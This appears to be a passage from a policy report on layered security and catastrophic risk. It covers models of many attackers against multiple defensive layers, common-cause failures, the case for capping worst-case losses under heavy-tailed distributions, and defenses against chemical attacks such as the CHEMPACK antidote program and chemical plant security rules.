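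The defender can keep up because an extra layer cuts every attempt's chance of success by more than half, while an extra attempt adds only its own small chance to the total. About eight more layers offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. A layer that fails half the time is just enough to offset a doubling.

Assuming that all layers are equally strong is conservative, because unequal layers with the same average failure rate are harder to get through. For example, if one layer never fails and another always fails, their average failure rate is 50%, but no attack passes both. Layers cost money, and Lohn notes that they can also slow computers down and annoy the people who use them, so there may be a practical limit to how many an organization can add.

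In a delay strategy, the defender expects each layer to fail eventually and uses the time to find the intruder. If breaking each layer takes as long as the defender takes, on average, to notice an intruder, the intruder gets through one layer unnoticed 37% of the time and through ten layers about once in 22,000 tries.

If AI speeds up both sides equally, those odds stay the same, but attackers can make more attempts in the same period. The defender needs about 14 more layers to offset a millionfold speedup. The defender is much worse off if only the attackers speed up. If intruders break layers in half the time and detection doesn't improve, the defender needs twice as many layers to stay even. Lohn says it is hard to predict which side will gain more speed. Software already scans networks automatically, and attackers who trick people still have to wait for a response. Many attackers also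 move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can slow them further by requiring human approval for risky actions.

### Attackers who learn

In Lohn's last model, attackers can learn from failure. Once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender detects the intrusion and repairs everything. The attacker can therefore beat the layers one at a time instead of all in one attempt.

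Lohn's main example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, of which 19 fail, so an attacker makes 285 failed attempts on average before getting through. The defender has a 5% chance of detecting each one. The chance of missing all 285 is 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Across 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 4.4%. By Lohn's estimate, doubling the number of layers, the detection rate or the number of attempts each layer takes would cut this to around 1 in 100 million. Doubling the number of attackers would only double that 4.4% chance.

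The 4.4% figure is too optimistic because it is calculated as if every attacker had average luck. Some attackers break a layer on the first or second attempt, which gives the defender almost no chance to notice, and a few of the 100,000 will be that lucky at layer after layer. If luck varies from attacker to attacker, as it would with repeated rolls of a die, an attacker passes one layer unnoticed about 51% of the time, compared with 38% in Lohn's calculation. On average, four or five of the 100,000 would then get through all 15 layers, and the chance of at least one breach would be about 99%.

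The defender needs about 22 layers to bring the risk back under 5%. Lohn's main result still holds after the correction, since the defender needs only three or four more layers against ten times as many attackers. His own formula gives two or three.

The same model helps estimate how much premise 4 matters, that attackers lose little when they fail. The model counts an attacker who starts over after detection as a new attacker. If 1,000 groups each try 100 times, there are 100,000 campaigns, and the defender needs 22 layers. If the police arrest each group the first time anyone detects it, there are only 1,000 campaigns, and the defender needs 15 layers, seven fewer, even when luck varies.

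Lohn also assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves, because anything they share might reach the defender. His 2019 paper includes a harder case, in which all attackers wear down the same layers while the defender tries to repair them. The number of layers needed then grows in proportion to the number of attackers. If repairing a layer takes ten days and breaking one takes a day, the defender needs more than 10 layers against one attacker and more than 1,000 against 100. Lohn calls this "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for an organization with many attackers, unless it can slow them down a great deal and make repairs quickly.

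### When one cause defeats every layer

The favorable arithmetic depends on the layers failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several layers together. The design writer Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The DC-10 airliner had three redundant hydraulic lines, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held them all.

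Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past every layer for the same reason, such as help from an employee with full access. Over 1,000 attempts, this shared cause alone gives the attackers a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, however many layers there are. The table shows the effect when each layer otherwise fails one time in ten.

| Number of layers | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, independent layers | Same, with a shared cause that works once in 1,000 tries |
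|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 63% |

The fourth layer helps in both columns, but after about the sixth, more layers add almost no protection for a defender whose layers share a weakness. The chance that each attempt succeeds then stays above some minimum, and the coverage problem's conclusion that more attackers make catastrophe nearly certain depends on that minimum. It lasts only as long as the shared cause remains, so money that would be wasted on a seventh layer may be well spent on removing the cause.

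For the 100,000 attackers in Lohn's example, a shared cause would have to defeat all the layers in fewer than about one in 2 million campaigns to keep the risk of any attack succeeding under 5%, even if the layers were otherwise perfect. In 2019, Lohn accounted for dependence between layers by multiplying the chance of failure by a fixed factor for each layer after the first, because a layer is more likely to fail when a similar one already has. If layers fail 10% of the time and the factor is 3, the defender needs 11 layers instead of 6 to reduce an attacker's chance of success per attempt to one in a million. That chance still shrinks toward zero with more layers, so the factor doesn't represent a fault that defeats all of them at once.

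Lohn also found that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among layers hurts. If 1,000 attackers all use the same method, the defender faces something closer to one attempt than to 1,000. He thinks this benefit is realistic because hackers form tight communities. AI that makes attempts more varied would reduce it.

Experiments on software suggest that independence is hard to achieve even when people aim for it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on one million inputs. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. These errors were accidental, and an attacker looking for shared weaknesses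 would presumably find more.

Testing can't easily rule out rare shared failures either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. To be 95% confident that a shared failure is rarer than once in 2 million tries, a defender would need to run about 6 million realistic trials without one. Estimates such as 1 in 100 million therefore come from the model, and nobody could confirm them for a real system.

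### Guards who watch the guards

In physical security, people are often the shared cause of failure. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts recommended more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the plants less secure. Besides common-cause failure, he described guards who work less carefully because they count on the others, and managers who take more risks because they feel safer. Norman adds that conscientious employees defeat security measures that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors.

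Guards can also be the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear sector.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards are not independent but questions how much each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's model of careless guards, a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each added guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force's overall effectiveness quickly approaches 100% and stays there for the largest forces Bunn considers. No public data show which version is more accurate.

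Bunn also thinks larger numbers can weaken a shared cause of failure. One traitor could be decisive when five guards are fighting three attackers, but probably not when there are twenty guards. A larger force also makes it possible to have two people present for every critical task. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation study, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though a simulation can't establish how strong the effects are at real facilities. Bunn recommends mock attacks, in which teams with nonlethal weapons try to break in. American nuclear facilities already hold these exercises, which have exposed weaknesses that the operators then corrected. But the guards know a test is under way, which probably makes them more alert than usual.

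Official descriptions of layered security tend to assume, without saying so, that the layers are independent. An article in International Airport Review on the US Transportation Security Administration says that each of the agency's layers can stop an attack alone, and that in combination "their security value is multiplied." RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) describes the same system as sometimes, but not always, effective. Layers can also weaken one another. *Lessons for Layering* (2020), by a specialist in testing physical security, says the most common problem with layered security is that people treat the existence of other layers as a reason not to improve any one of them.

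### Few layers and skilled attackers

Many targets have fewer than five layers. Lohn mentions web services exposed directly to the internet, which may have little more than a firewall and some checks on what users type. With two independent layers that each fail one time in ten, one attempt in 100 gets through, and 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A third such layer would cut that to about 10%. Adding a layer works as well as before, but only for a defender who has somewhere to put it.

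Adding layers offsets a rise in the number of attacks more easily than a rise in attackers' skill. Ten layers that each fail half the time let through about one attempt in 1,000. If attackers improve until they beat each layer 75% of the time, the defender needs 24 layers for the same result, and at 90%, 66 layers. Lohn's 2019 paper suggests that militaries and operators of critical infrastructure are in roughly this position, facing few but very capable attackers. If AI only lets more people try, a few extra layers can offset even a large rise in attempts. If it also makes each attempt better, the defender may need many times more layers. If it strengthens the layers as well, the effect could go either way.

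Lohn's results carry over only partly to physical threats. Some differences help the defender. Physical attacks need people, materials and time, so nobody faces 100,000 campaigns against one port or reservoir, and a failed attempt can end in prison. Other differences hurt the defender. A software company can send one repair to every customer, but a new physical barrier protects one place and takes much longer to build. In biology, the barriers to an attack include controls on materials, police work and the difficulty of the science. These may not work as separate layers, because a state program or a trained insider may begin past several of them, which is effectively a common-cause failure.

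The models also treat every breach alike. A 5% chance of one breach would be a very good result for a company that can restore its files from a backup, but a poor one for a government trying to prevent the deliberate release of a pandemic pathogen. The government would want a far smaller chance, so it would need both more layers and rarer shared causes of failure.

### The argument from history

Some writers doubt that cheaper attacks will change much, because earlier technologies also made attacks cheaper without much effect. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet computer crime does not threaten a large share of the internet economy. Death rates in war varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as weapons advanced from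 swords to airstrikes. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are usually defenders too. A country that invades has to hold what it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that favors offense doesn't clearly favor anyone. A follow-up essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders spend more when they have more to lose. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers were worth.

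The war data are weak evidence for this because, as Cullen (2024) observes in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, worldwide deaths don't measure the balance between two particular sides. Defense had a strong advantage in the First World War, which is partly why the war was long and deadly. Cullen suggests looking at territory instead. Four states now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the largest political groups controlled in prehistory.

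Damage may also stay flat while the balance between offense and defense shifts. During the Second World War, governments often broke enemy codes by assembling teams of brilliant people. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly. That was a large shift toward defense, but it didn't eliminate computer crime, because people responded by putting much more of value online. A shift toward offense could likewise lead people to put less at risk, keeping losses steady.

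The flat trend in war deaths also hides large swings, between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Cullen notes that wars at the top of that range had no precedent before 1600 but came several times a century afterwards. A commenter replied that wars may not have become deadlier for the countries fighting them. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely affected the world total, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once. Cullen accepted the point. Either way, a stable average does not protect people who live through a peak, and a temporary advantage for offense has been enough for some states to destroy others permanently.

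Tabarrok's explanation is weakest for the attackers who matter most to the coverage problem. A small group planning a biological attack has no territory to hold and may not care whether others copy its methods. The spending that restores the balance also tends to come after defenders have seen what a new weapon can do. That works for drones and computer fraud, where early losses are limited and defenders learn from them. The Course Correct argues that people can't make potentially catastrophic biotechnology safer by releasing early versions and correcting mistakes. The same objection applies to a defense that improves only after an attack.

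## What it means to cap the worst outcomes

Layers and guards make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce the damage from one that does. Premise 5 of the coverage problem, that one success is enough for mass casualties, is about the amount of damage, so testing it requires looking at how a defense changes the whole range of possible losses, from common small ones to rare enormous ones.

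### Rarer, smaller or bounded

Researchers often describe deaths in wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics with a power law. If *X* is the number of deaths in an event and *m* is the smallest event counted, the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is:

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 0.5, an event 100 times as large is ten times as rare, whatever the starting size.

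A defense can change this distribution in three ways:

- It can make events rarer. Stopping 90% of attacks at random leaves a chance of 0.1 × (*m*/*x*)^α.
- It can shrink every event by the same factor. If treatment saves half the victims each time, an event kills more than *x* people only if it would otherwise have killed more than 2*x*. The chance of that is (1/2)^α × (*m*/*x*)^α.
- It can bound the size of events. The formula then holds up to some maximum, and the chance of anything larger is zero.

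Stopping events and shrinking them both multiply the formula by a constant, which leaves α unchanged. With α at 0.5, halving every death toll makes events that kill more than a million people only 29% rarer. Cutting off the tail requires a cap on how many people an event can kill.

Insurers make the same distinction when they pass risks on to other companies, called reinsurers. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) explains that having a reinsurer pay a fixed share of every claim shrinks the insurer's losses but does not "improve the shape of the tail." Another kind of contract has the reinsurer pay whatever part of a claim exceeds an agreed amount, which caps the insurer's loss. But the reinsurer usually pays only up to a limit, and the insurer bears anything beyond it. Insurers therefore often buy several such contracts, one on top of another,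 until they consider the remaining risk negligible.

### A worked example

Suppose that α is 0.5, that the smallest event kills *m* = 1,000 people, and that no event can kill more than the world's population of *H* = 8 billion. The expected loss is the area under the curve of P(*X* > *x*) from zero to *H*. For α = 0.5, that area is 2√(*mH*) − *m*, or about 5.7 million deaths per event.

Half of all events in this example kill fewer than 4,000 people. About one in 2,800 kills everyone, and those events account for half of the expected loss.

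A defense that stops 90% of attacks cuts expected deaths tenfold, to about 570,000 per attempted attack, and so does one that saves nine out of ten victims in every attack. Capping deaths at one million per attack cuts the expected number about 91-fold, to about 62,000, even though the cap prevents no attacks and changes the outcome of only the 3% that would have killed more than a million people.

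The three defenses also differ in what happens when attackers try more often. Ten times as many attempts cancel the benefit of stopping 90% of attacks, and the chance of an event that kills billions returns to its level before the defense. With the cap, total deaths rise tenfold, but still no single event kills more than a million people.

### How much depends on the exponent

The exponent of 0.5 is an illustration that keeps the arithmetic simple, not an estimate for any kind of attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used a similar exponent, about 0.5, for chemical and biological terrorism in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They took it from earlier research and extended the curve to attacks that kill more than five billion people. They call this extrapolation naive and stress that their estimates are very uncertain. Past attacks provide little evidence about events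 of that size. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that they cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anyone, and those killed five people.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and found a tail equivalent to an α of about two-thirds. A power law with an α of 1 or less has an infinite average unless something limits it. Wars can't kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as the limit. The expected size of a large war was then roughly two to three times the average in the historical record, because the record doesn't yet contain the largest wars the curve allows.

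The evidence on epidemics is less clear. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb concluded that deaths from epidemics also have an extremely heavy tail. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed their 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, fit the data equally well. The power-law exponent was also unstable, rising from 0.34 for epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people as Corral restricted the data to larger ones.

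The value of a cap depends heavily on these differences. If α is two-thirds and everything else in the example stays the same, a cap at one million deaths cuts the expected loss from about 598,000 to 28,000. That 21-fold reduction is still about twice as good as stopping 90% of events. If α is 1.5, the expected loss is only about 3,000 and the same cap reduces it by 2%, so stopping attacks is far more useful. The case for giving priority to caps therefore depends on a heavy tail, and the evidence for a heavy tail in deliberate attacks is mostly extrapolation.

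### When the cap fails

No real defense is certain to hold. Suppose the cap at one million deaths fails at random in one event out of 100, and nothing else limits the deaths when it fails. The expected loss then rises from about 62,000 to about 118,000, and nearly half of the new total comes from the failures. If the cap fails in one event out of ten, the expected loss is about 620,000, slightly more than with a defense that stops 90% of attacks but has no cap.

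The expected loss depends even more on which events the cap fails in. A hospital system or a stockpile might be adequate in ordinary emergencies and fail in the largest ones. In this example, the largest 1% of events are those that would kill more than 10 million people. If the cap fails only in those events, the expected loss is about 5.6 million deaths, which is less than 1% lower than with no cap, even though the cap works in 99% of events.

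| Defense | Expected deaths per attempted attack | Chance of more than 1 million deaths | Chance of more than 100 million deaths | Largest possible event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 million | 1 in 32 | 1 in 320 | 8 billion |
| Stops 90% of attacks | 570,000 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 3,200 | 8 billion |
| Saves 90% of victims in every event | 570,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 800 million |
| Cap at 1 million deaths | 62,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
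| Same cap, fails at random in 1% of events | 118,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 32,000 | 8 billion |
| Same cap, fails in the largest 1% of events | 5.6 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 320 | 8 billion |

So a cap is about as useful as it is reliable in the worst cases, and that reliability is the hardest thing to measure. In the example, a hundred events would test the cap only about three times, because the other 97 would have stayed below a million deaths anyway. Estimates of natural limits have the same weakness. Albrecher and Beirlant estimate from 34 years of data that Germany's annual flood losses can't exceed about 0.28% of the value of its buildings. One flood worse than any in those years could prove the estimate wrong.

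A second cap behind the first can be more useful than a better first cap. Suppose a second cap limits the event to 10 million when the cap at one million fails. The expected loss is about 64,000, even if the second cap fails one time in 100. Making the first cap ten times more reliable would reduce the loss only to about 68,000. The benefit of a second cap depends on the two caps failing independently, so a common-cause failure would remove most of it.

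Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, studied a similar problem with a model of forest fires. A forester divides a forest into patches with firebreaks, which take up land that could grow trees, and a single spark burns the patch where it lands. A forester who wants the largest average harvest puts many firebreaks where sparks are likely and leaves large patches where they are unlikely, and the sizes of the fires then follow a power law. If the forester is instead averse to very large losses, the best design has smaller patches where fires are unlikely, which cuts off the tail of the fire-size distribution.

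In Newman and colleagues' simulation, this protection reduced the average harvest only slightly, from 90.4% of the forest to 90.0% with moderate aversion to large losses and to 88.8% with strong aversion. They warn that the reduction could be larger in other models. They also conjecture that the cautious design would survive mistakes better, because a gap in a firebreak would join two small patches instead of two large ones. The comparison suggests that a defender should consider how much an event can grow after a cap fails, as well as how often the cap fails.

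A defense can also thin the tail without setting a fixed maximum. Albrecher and Beirlant call this tempering, and give the example of insurers who inspect the largest claims more closely. Suppose that in the worked example each additional million deaths cuts the chance of a still larger event by a further factor of about 2.7. The expected loss is then about 55,000, slightly lower than with a perfect cap at one million. Events of several million deaths remain possible, but the chance of one that kills more than 10 million is about 1 in 2 million. To have this effect, a defense must work better as events get larger, whereas a hospital system works worse as it fills up.

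Something like tempering may occur in civil wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) analyzed yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tended to become less intense the next year, while wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. In the paper's model, this difference can explain why civil wars rarely reach the size of the largest interstate wars. The study doesn't establish why very intense civil wars tend to subside, so it gives little guidance on how to produce this effect deliberately.

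### Attackers who go around the cap

The figure of 118,000 is based on the assumption that the cap fails at random. That is reasonable for earthquakes and most epidemics, but an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would look for the cases in which the cap fails. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticize analysts who apply methods developed for engineered systems to terrorism, because terrorists can research different attacks before choosing one. They also point out that an analyst's judgment of which attacks are likely can become wrong if attackers learn of it and act on it. By the same reasoning, a cap that would have held in 99% of past events may hold much less often against people who have studied it.

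Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common and both have the distribution of losses in the worked example. A defender perfectly caps losses from one kind at one million deaths and does nothing about the other. If attackers don't react, the expected loss per attack falls from 5.7 million deaths to 2.9 million. If they all switch to the other kind, it returns to 5.7 million.

If the other kind of attack has a natural limit of, say, 10,000 deaths, the expected loss instead falls to about 5,300 when attackers switch, so displacement helps the defender. Caps therefore need to cover all the kinds of attack whose harm could otherwise grow very large, but no others. There are probably far fewer of these kinds than there are targets. Capping one of them helps little against determined attackers if they can switch to another that is uncapped.

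*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reaches a related conclusion about dividing a limited budget among sites. In its model, the best policy against chance is to concentrate on priority sites where the money does the most good, while the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread the money to lower the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Spreading money over thousands of buildings has the problems that Bier and Mueller describe. Spreading it over a handful of catastrophic kinds of attack is more practical. There, it means defenders should strengthen the weakest cap before perfecting one that already holds.

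Attackers might also try to overwhelm a cap by striking several times at once. A response team that can contain one event may not be able to contain five. Zhuang and Bier show that an attacker who is willing to gamble for greater damage may attack two targets together even when neither would be worth attacking alone, and suggest that this may help explain why the attackers of 11 September 2001 chose four targets. Insurers can buy a contract that adds up all the claims from one catastrophe and treats them as a single claim. Similarly, a government that wants to bound its total loss has to plan for simultaneous events as well as single ones.

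These objections apply less to attackers who don't study the defenses or don't aim for the highest death toll. Mueller's evidence suggests that many attackers have been like this. But the heavy tail comes from attacks that could kill millions, and an attacker trying to carry out one of those seems more likely than most to look for gaps in a cap.

Responding to natural epidemics provides some practice at capping the harm from contagious disease. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, find that a defender should choose protection against all hazards when it is cheap enough, and drop it once it costs more than separate protections against disasters and terrorism combined. But success against natural outbreaks would overstate how well a cap works against attackers, who, unlike natural pathogens, can choose where to strike based on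 the defenses.

A measure against biological, chemical or infrastructure attacks can make them rarer, shrink them or cap them. Arrests make attacks rarer, and medical treatment usually shrinks them. The same measure can fall into different categories depending on how well it works. In the simplest model of an epidemic, lowering the reproduction number from 3 to 2 shrinks the event only slightly, reducing the share of people who eventually catch the disease from 94% to 80%. Lowering it to 0.8, where an outbreak dies out, is a cap if the response begins while few people are infected. Respirators and clean indoor air might be able to do this.

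## Chemical releases, where harm stays local

A chemical attack can injure thousands of people, but it can't grow the way an outbreak does. A gas cloud thins as it spreads through more air, and beyond some distance it stops harming anyone. The quantity released and the way it disperses limit the harm before any defender acts. Contaminated clothing can expose rescuers, but exposed people don't produce more of the chemical, so the reproduction number is close to zero. Premise 5 of the coverage problem, that nobody can contain the harm after one successful attack, is therefore mostly false for chemicals.

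### From Tokyo to Bhopal

On 20 March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in five train cars on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency that counts the victims who received benefit payments. The five releases killed fewer than three people each on average. Nine months earlier, the cult had killed eight people and injured 140 in a residential area of Matsumoto.

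Most chemical attacks have done less harm. *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks* cites US government statistics on 239 chemical incidents between 1950 and 2005, which killed an average of seven people and injured 51 per incident. When attacks are repeated, the toll grows roughly in proportion to their number. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq carried out 15 attacks with an industrial chemical and killed 115 people, or about eight per attack, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*.

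The worst chemical release on record came from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where toxic gas leaked in December 1984 and exposed more than half a million people. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* puts the deaths at more than 3,800. Official records cited in Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* estimates up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives the highest figure, up to 30,000.

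The estimates differ partly because some cover days and others decades. Nobody measured people's exposure at the time, and many of those exposed fled and never returned. The harm was local, since the gas spread only about 7 km from the plant. But even the lowest count is higher than the death toll of 11 September 2001.

Danzig (2009), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*, groups chemical attacks with conventional explosives and computer attacks, which can do great damage but lack the "broad-scale potential" of biological and nuclear weapons. He thinks the difference can be a factor of ten. But US Department of Homeland Security officials estimate that chemicals from high-risk plants could do harm ranging from deaths at the plant to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion. They also estimate that more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such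 a plant. Both estimates appear in *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The report gives no death toll for the nuclear comparison, so it is hard to tell how far above Bhopal the department puts the upper limit.

### How many attacks would break the local limit

One way to judge the local limit is to estimate how many attacks it would take to kill a million people, the cap in the earlier worked example.

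| Deaths per attack | Basis | Attacks needed to kill 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Average of the 15 attacks in Iraq | about 130,000 |
| 13 | Tokyo | about 77,000 |
| 5,295 | Bhopal, official count | about 190 |
| 30,000 | Bhopal, highest estimate | 34 |

Even on the highest estimate, attackers would need dozens of disasters the size of Bhopal at nearly the same time, before governments could react. A plan for that many large releases would need many people and give the police many chances to discover it, although coordinated attacks do happen. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found that about 15% of 353 chemical incidents involved more than one attack. It also found that recorded incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021, for reasons the study could not establish.

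If the department's nuclear comparison meant 100,000 deaths from one release, ten attacks would be enough. That figure is only an illustration, but it shows that the fact that harm stays local is reassuring only if the largest possible release isn't much worse than Bhopal.

This limit also means that expected deaths would still fall greatly if better defenses against pandemics pushed some attackers toward chemicals. If the attackers in the earlier example switched from an uncapped kind of attack to one with a natural limit of 30,000 deaths, the expected loss per attack would fall from 5.7 million deaths to about 10,000.

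### Minutes to respond

An outbreak takes days or weeks to grow, so responders can go where it appears and contain it. A chemical can kill within minutes, so whatever helps the victims has to be nearby before the attack. Defenders must again cover nearly everywhere, but they gain less by doing so, because faster treatment saves lives but isn't what keeps the harm local.

The United States prepares for releases of nerve agents, the group of poisons that includes sarin, through a program called CHEMPACK. Stear's *CHEMPACK Program Overview* explains that the national stockpile of medicines took 12 hours to respond, which was too long. In 2002 the government began placing containers of antidotes in communities, mostly in hospitals and fire stations. ASPR, the federal health office in charge of preparedness, counts 1,974 containers and says that more than 90% of the population is within an hour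 of one. Local officials can open them without federal approval. According to HHS's *CHEMPACK*, an ambulance-type container can treat 454 people and a hospital-type container 1,000. HeraldNet's *Feds shipping drugs in case of chemical attacks* reported in 2004 that the containers had cost $56 million in 2003 and that about $34 million more was budgeted for 2004.

An hour is still slow for a nerve agent. New York City has two mobile units whose drivers leave within one to three minutes of an alert, so that firefighters can treat people within three to six minutes, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Extending that speed to the whole country would be expensive, because a vehicle with six minutes to arrive instead of sixty can cover about a tenth of the distance, and therefore about a hundredth of the area. Covering the same territory would take nearly 200,000 containers. The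 number would be smaller in practice because people live close together in cities, but the cost would still rise much faster than the response time fell.

FEMA, the federal emergency agency, notes that the containers are useful only against nerve agents and some pesticides, that they hold no protective equipment for responders, and that most jurisdictions lack effective plans for moving the contents. According to Domestic Preparedness, a journal for emergency managers, the program hasn't changed since its creation, while the population has grown by 30 million. The program is also unlikely to grow, because a new site can get a container only if another site returns one, according to *CHEMPACK Essentials Training* (2024), a training for hospitals from NPAIHB, a health board that serves tribes in the Northwest.

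Fixed detectors are meant to save minutes at the start of a release. After the slow and chaotic response in Tokyo, American agencies developed PROTECT, a detection and crisis-management system for subways. Domestic Preparedness' *Revisiting PROTECT* describes it as the product of two decades of federal research. Detectors help only if an alarm leads to action, such as controlling the airflow and choosing good evacuation routes. In field tests at a large American airport in 2000, these two measures significantly reduced expected casualties, according to *PROTECT*, a fact sheet from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which funded the work.

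Cost has been the main barrier to wider use. Domestic Preparedness reported when the system was new that neither federal grants nor transit budgets covered it. False alarms are also a problem. If each of 400 stations had one false alarm a year, a city would evacuate a station more than once a day on average, and passengers would soon stop taking alarms seriously. MIT (2025) described the end of a multiyear study of how vapors and particles move through the New York subway, which will help the transit authority choose a cost-effective detection system. Placing a few detectors according to airflow would cost much less than covering every platform.

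Decontamination, the removal of a chemical from skin and clothing, has the weakest evidence. Castro-Delgado and colleagues cite research suggesting that washing with water, the usual method, can make the skin absorb more of some chemicals, and that dry methods work for certain agents. Quickly taking off contaminated clothing improves survival. Countries follow different procedures, and there is little evidence that existing systems for sorting chemical casualties by urgency are valid.

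### Controls on weapons, ingredients and stocks

Detectors and antidotes protect only the places that have them, but keeping dangerous chemicals away from attackers, or reducing the amount available to release, protects every site at once.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to make, keep or use chemical weapons and obliges them to outlaw the same acts by people on their territory. Its members finished destroying their declared weapons, roughly 72,000 tonnes, in 2023 under international inspection. The treaty makes attacks rarer, and destroying the weapons reduced the size of the worst possible theft or military attack. The treaty can't stop a member from cheating. Inspectors found that Syria's forces used chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013.

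Governments also license exports of precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals. These controls make attacks rarer and limit the quantities an attacker can collect, but many precursors have ordinary uses, and GAO reports that chemicals go into 96% of American manufactured goods. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) found that the wide availability of starting materials and instructions has made misuse easier. It also concluded that terrorists have so far done more harm with chemicals than with biological or radiological agents. Governments therefore shouldn't neglect chemical attacks just because the harm from each one stays local.

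Safer industrial processes are the only measure here that caps the harm a site can cause. A plant can't release more than it holds, whether the cause is an accident, a storm, a bomb or a disloyal employee, so storing less of a dangerous chemical, or replacing it with a milder one, lowers the worst case. At Bhopal, the worst case grew. Officials first approved the plant only to mix pesticides from ingredients that it imported in relatively small quantities, but competition led the company to make ingredients on site, in an area of the city zoned for light industry and commerce. Smaller stocks may require more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto roads and railways.

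Security rules for chemical plants harden targets and also have some of this effect. From 2007, the US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities (7%), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged to be high-risk, mainly because of the quantities and concentrations of chemicals they held. These plants had to meet 18 security standards and accept inspections. An attacker could turn to the other 93%, but most of those have less to release, so displacement would usually reduce the harm. Plants could also leave the program by cutting their stocks, which presumably gave some owners a reason to do so. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026) quotes the administration's 2026 budget proposal, which listed a cut of $40 million and 178 positions for the program. That is about $12,500 per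 high-risk plant, not counting what the owners spent.

In HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*, a CISA official arguing for the return of the chemical security program wrote that its inspectors visited about 160 sites a month, found security gaps at more than a third of them, and raised security at high-risk plants by nearly 60% on average. The 60% is the agency's own measure, and nobody knows how many attacks the program prevented.

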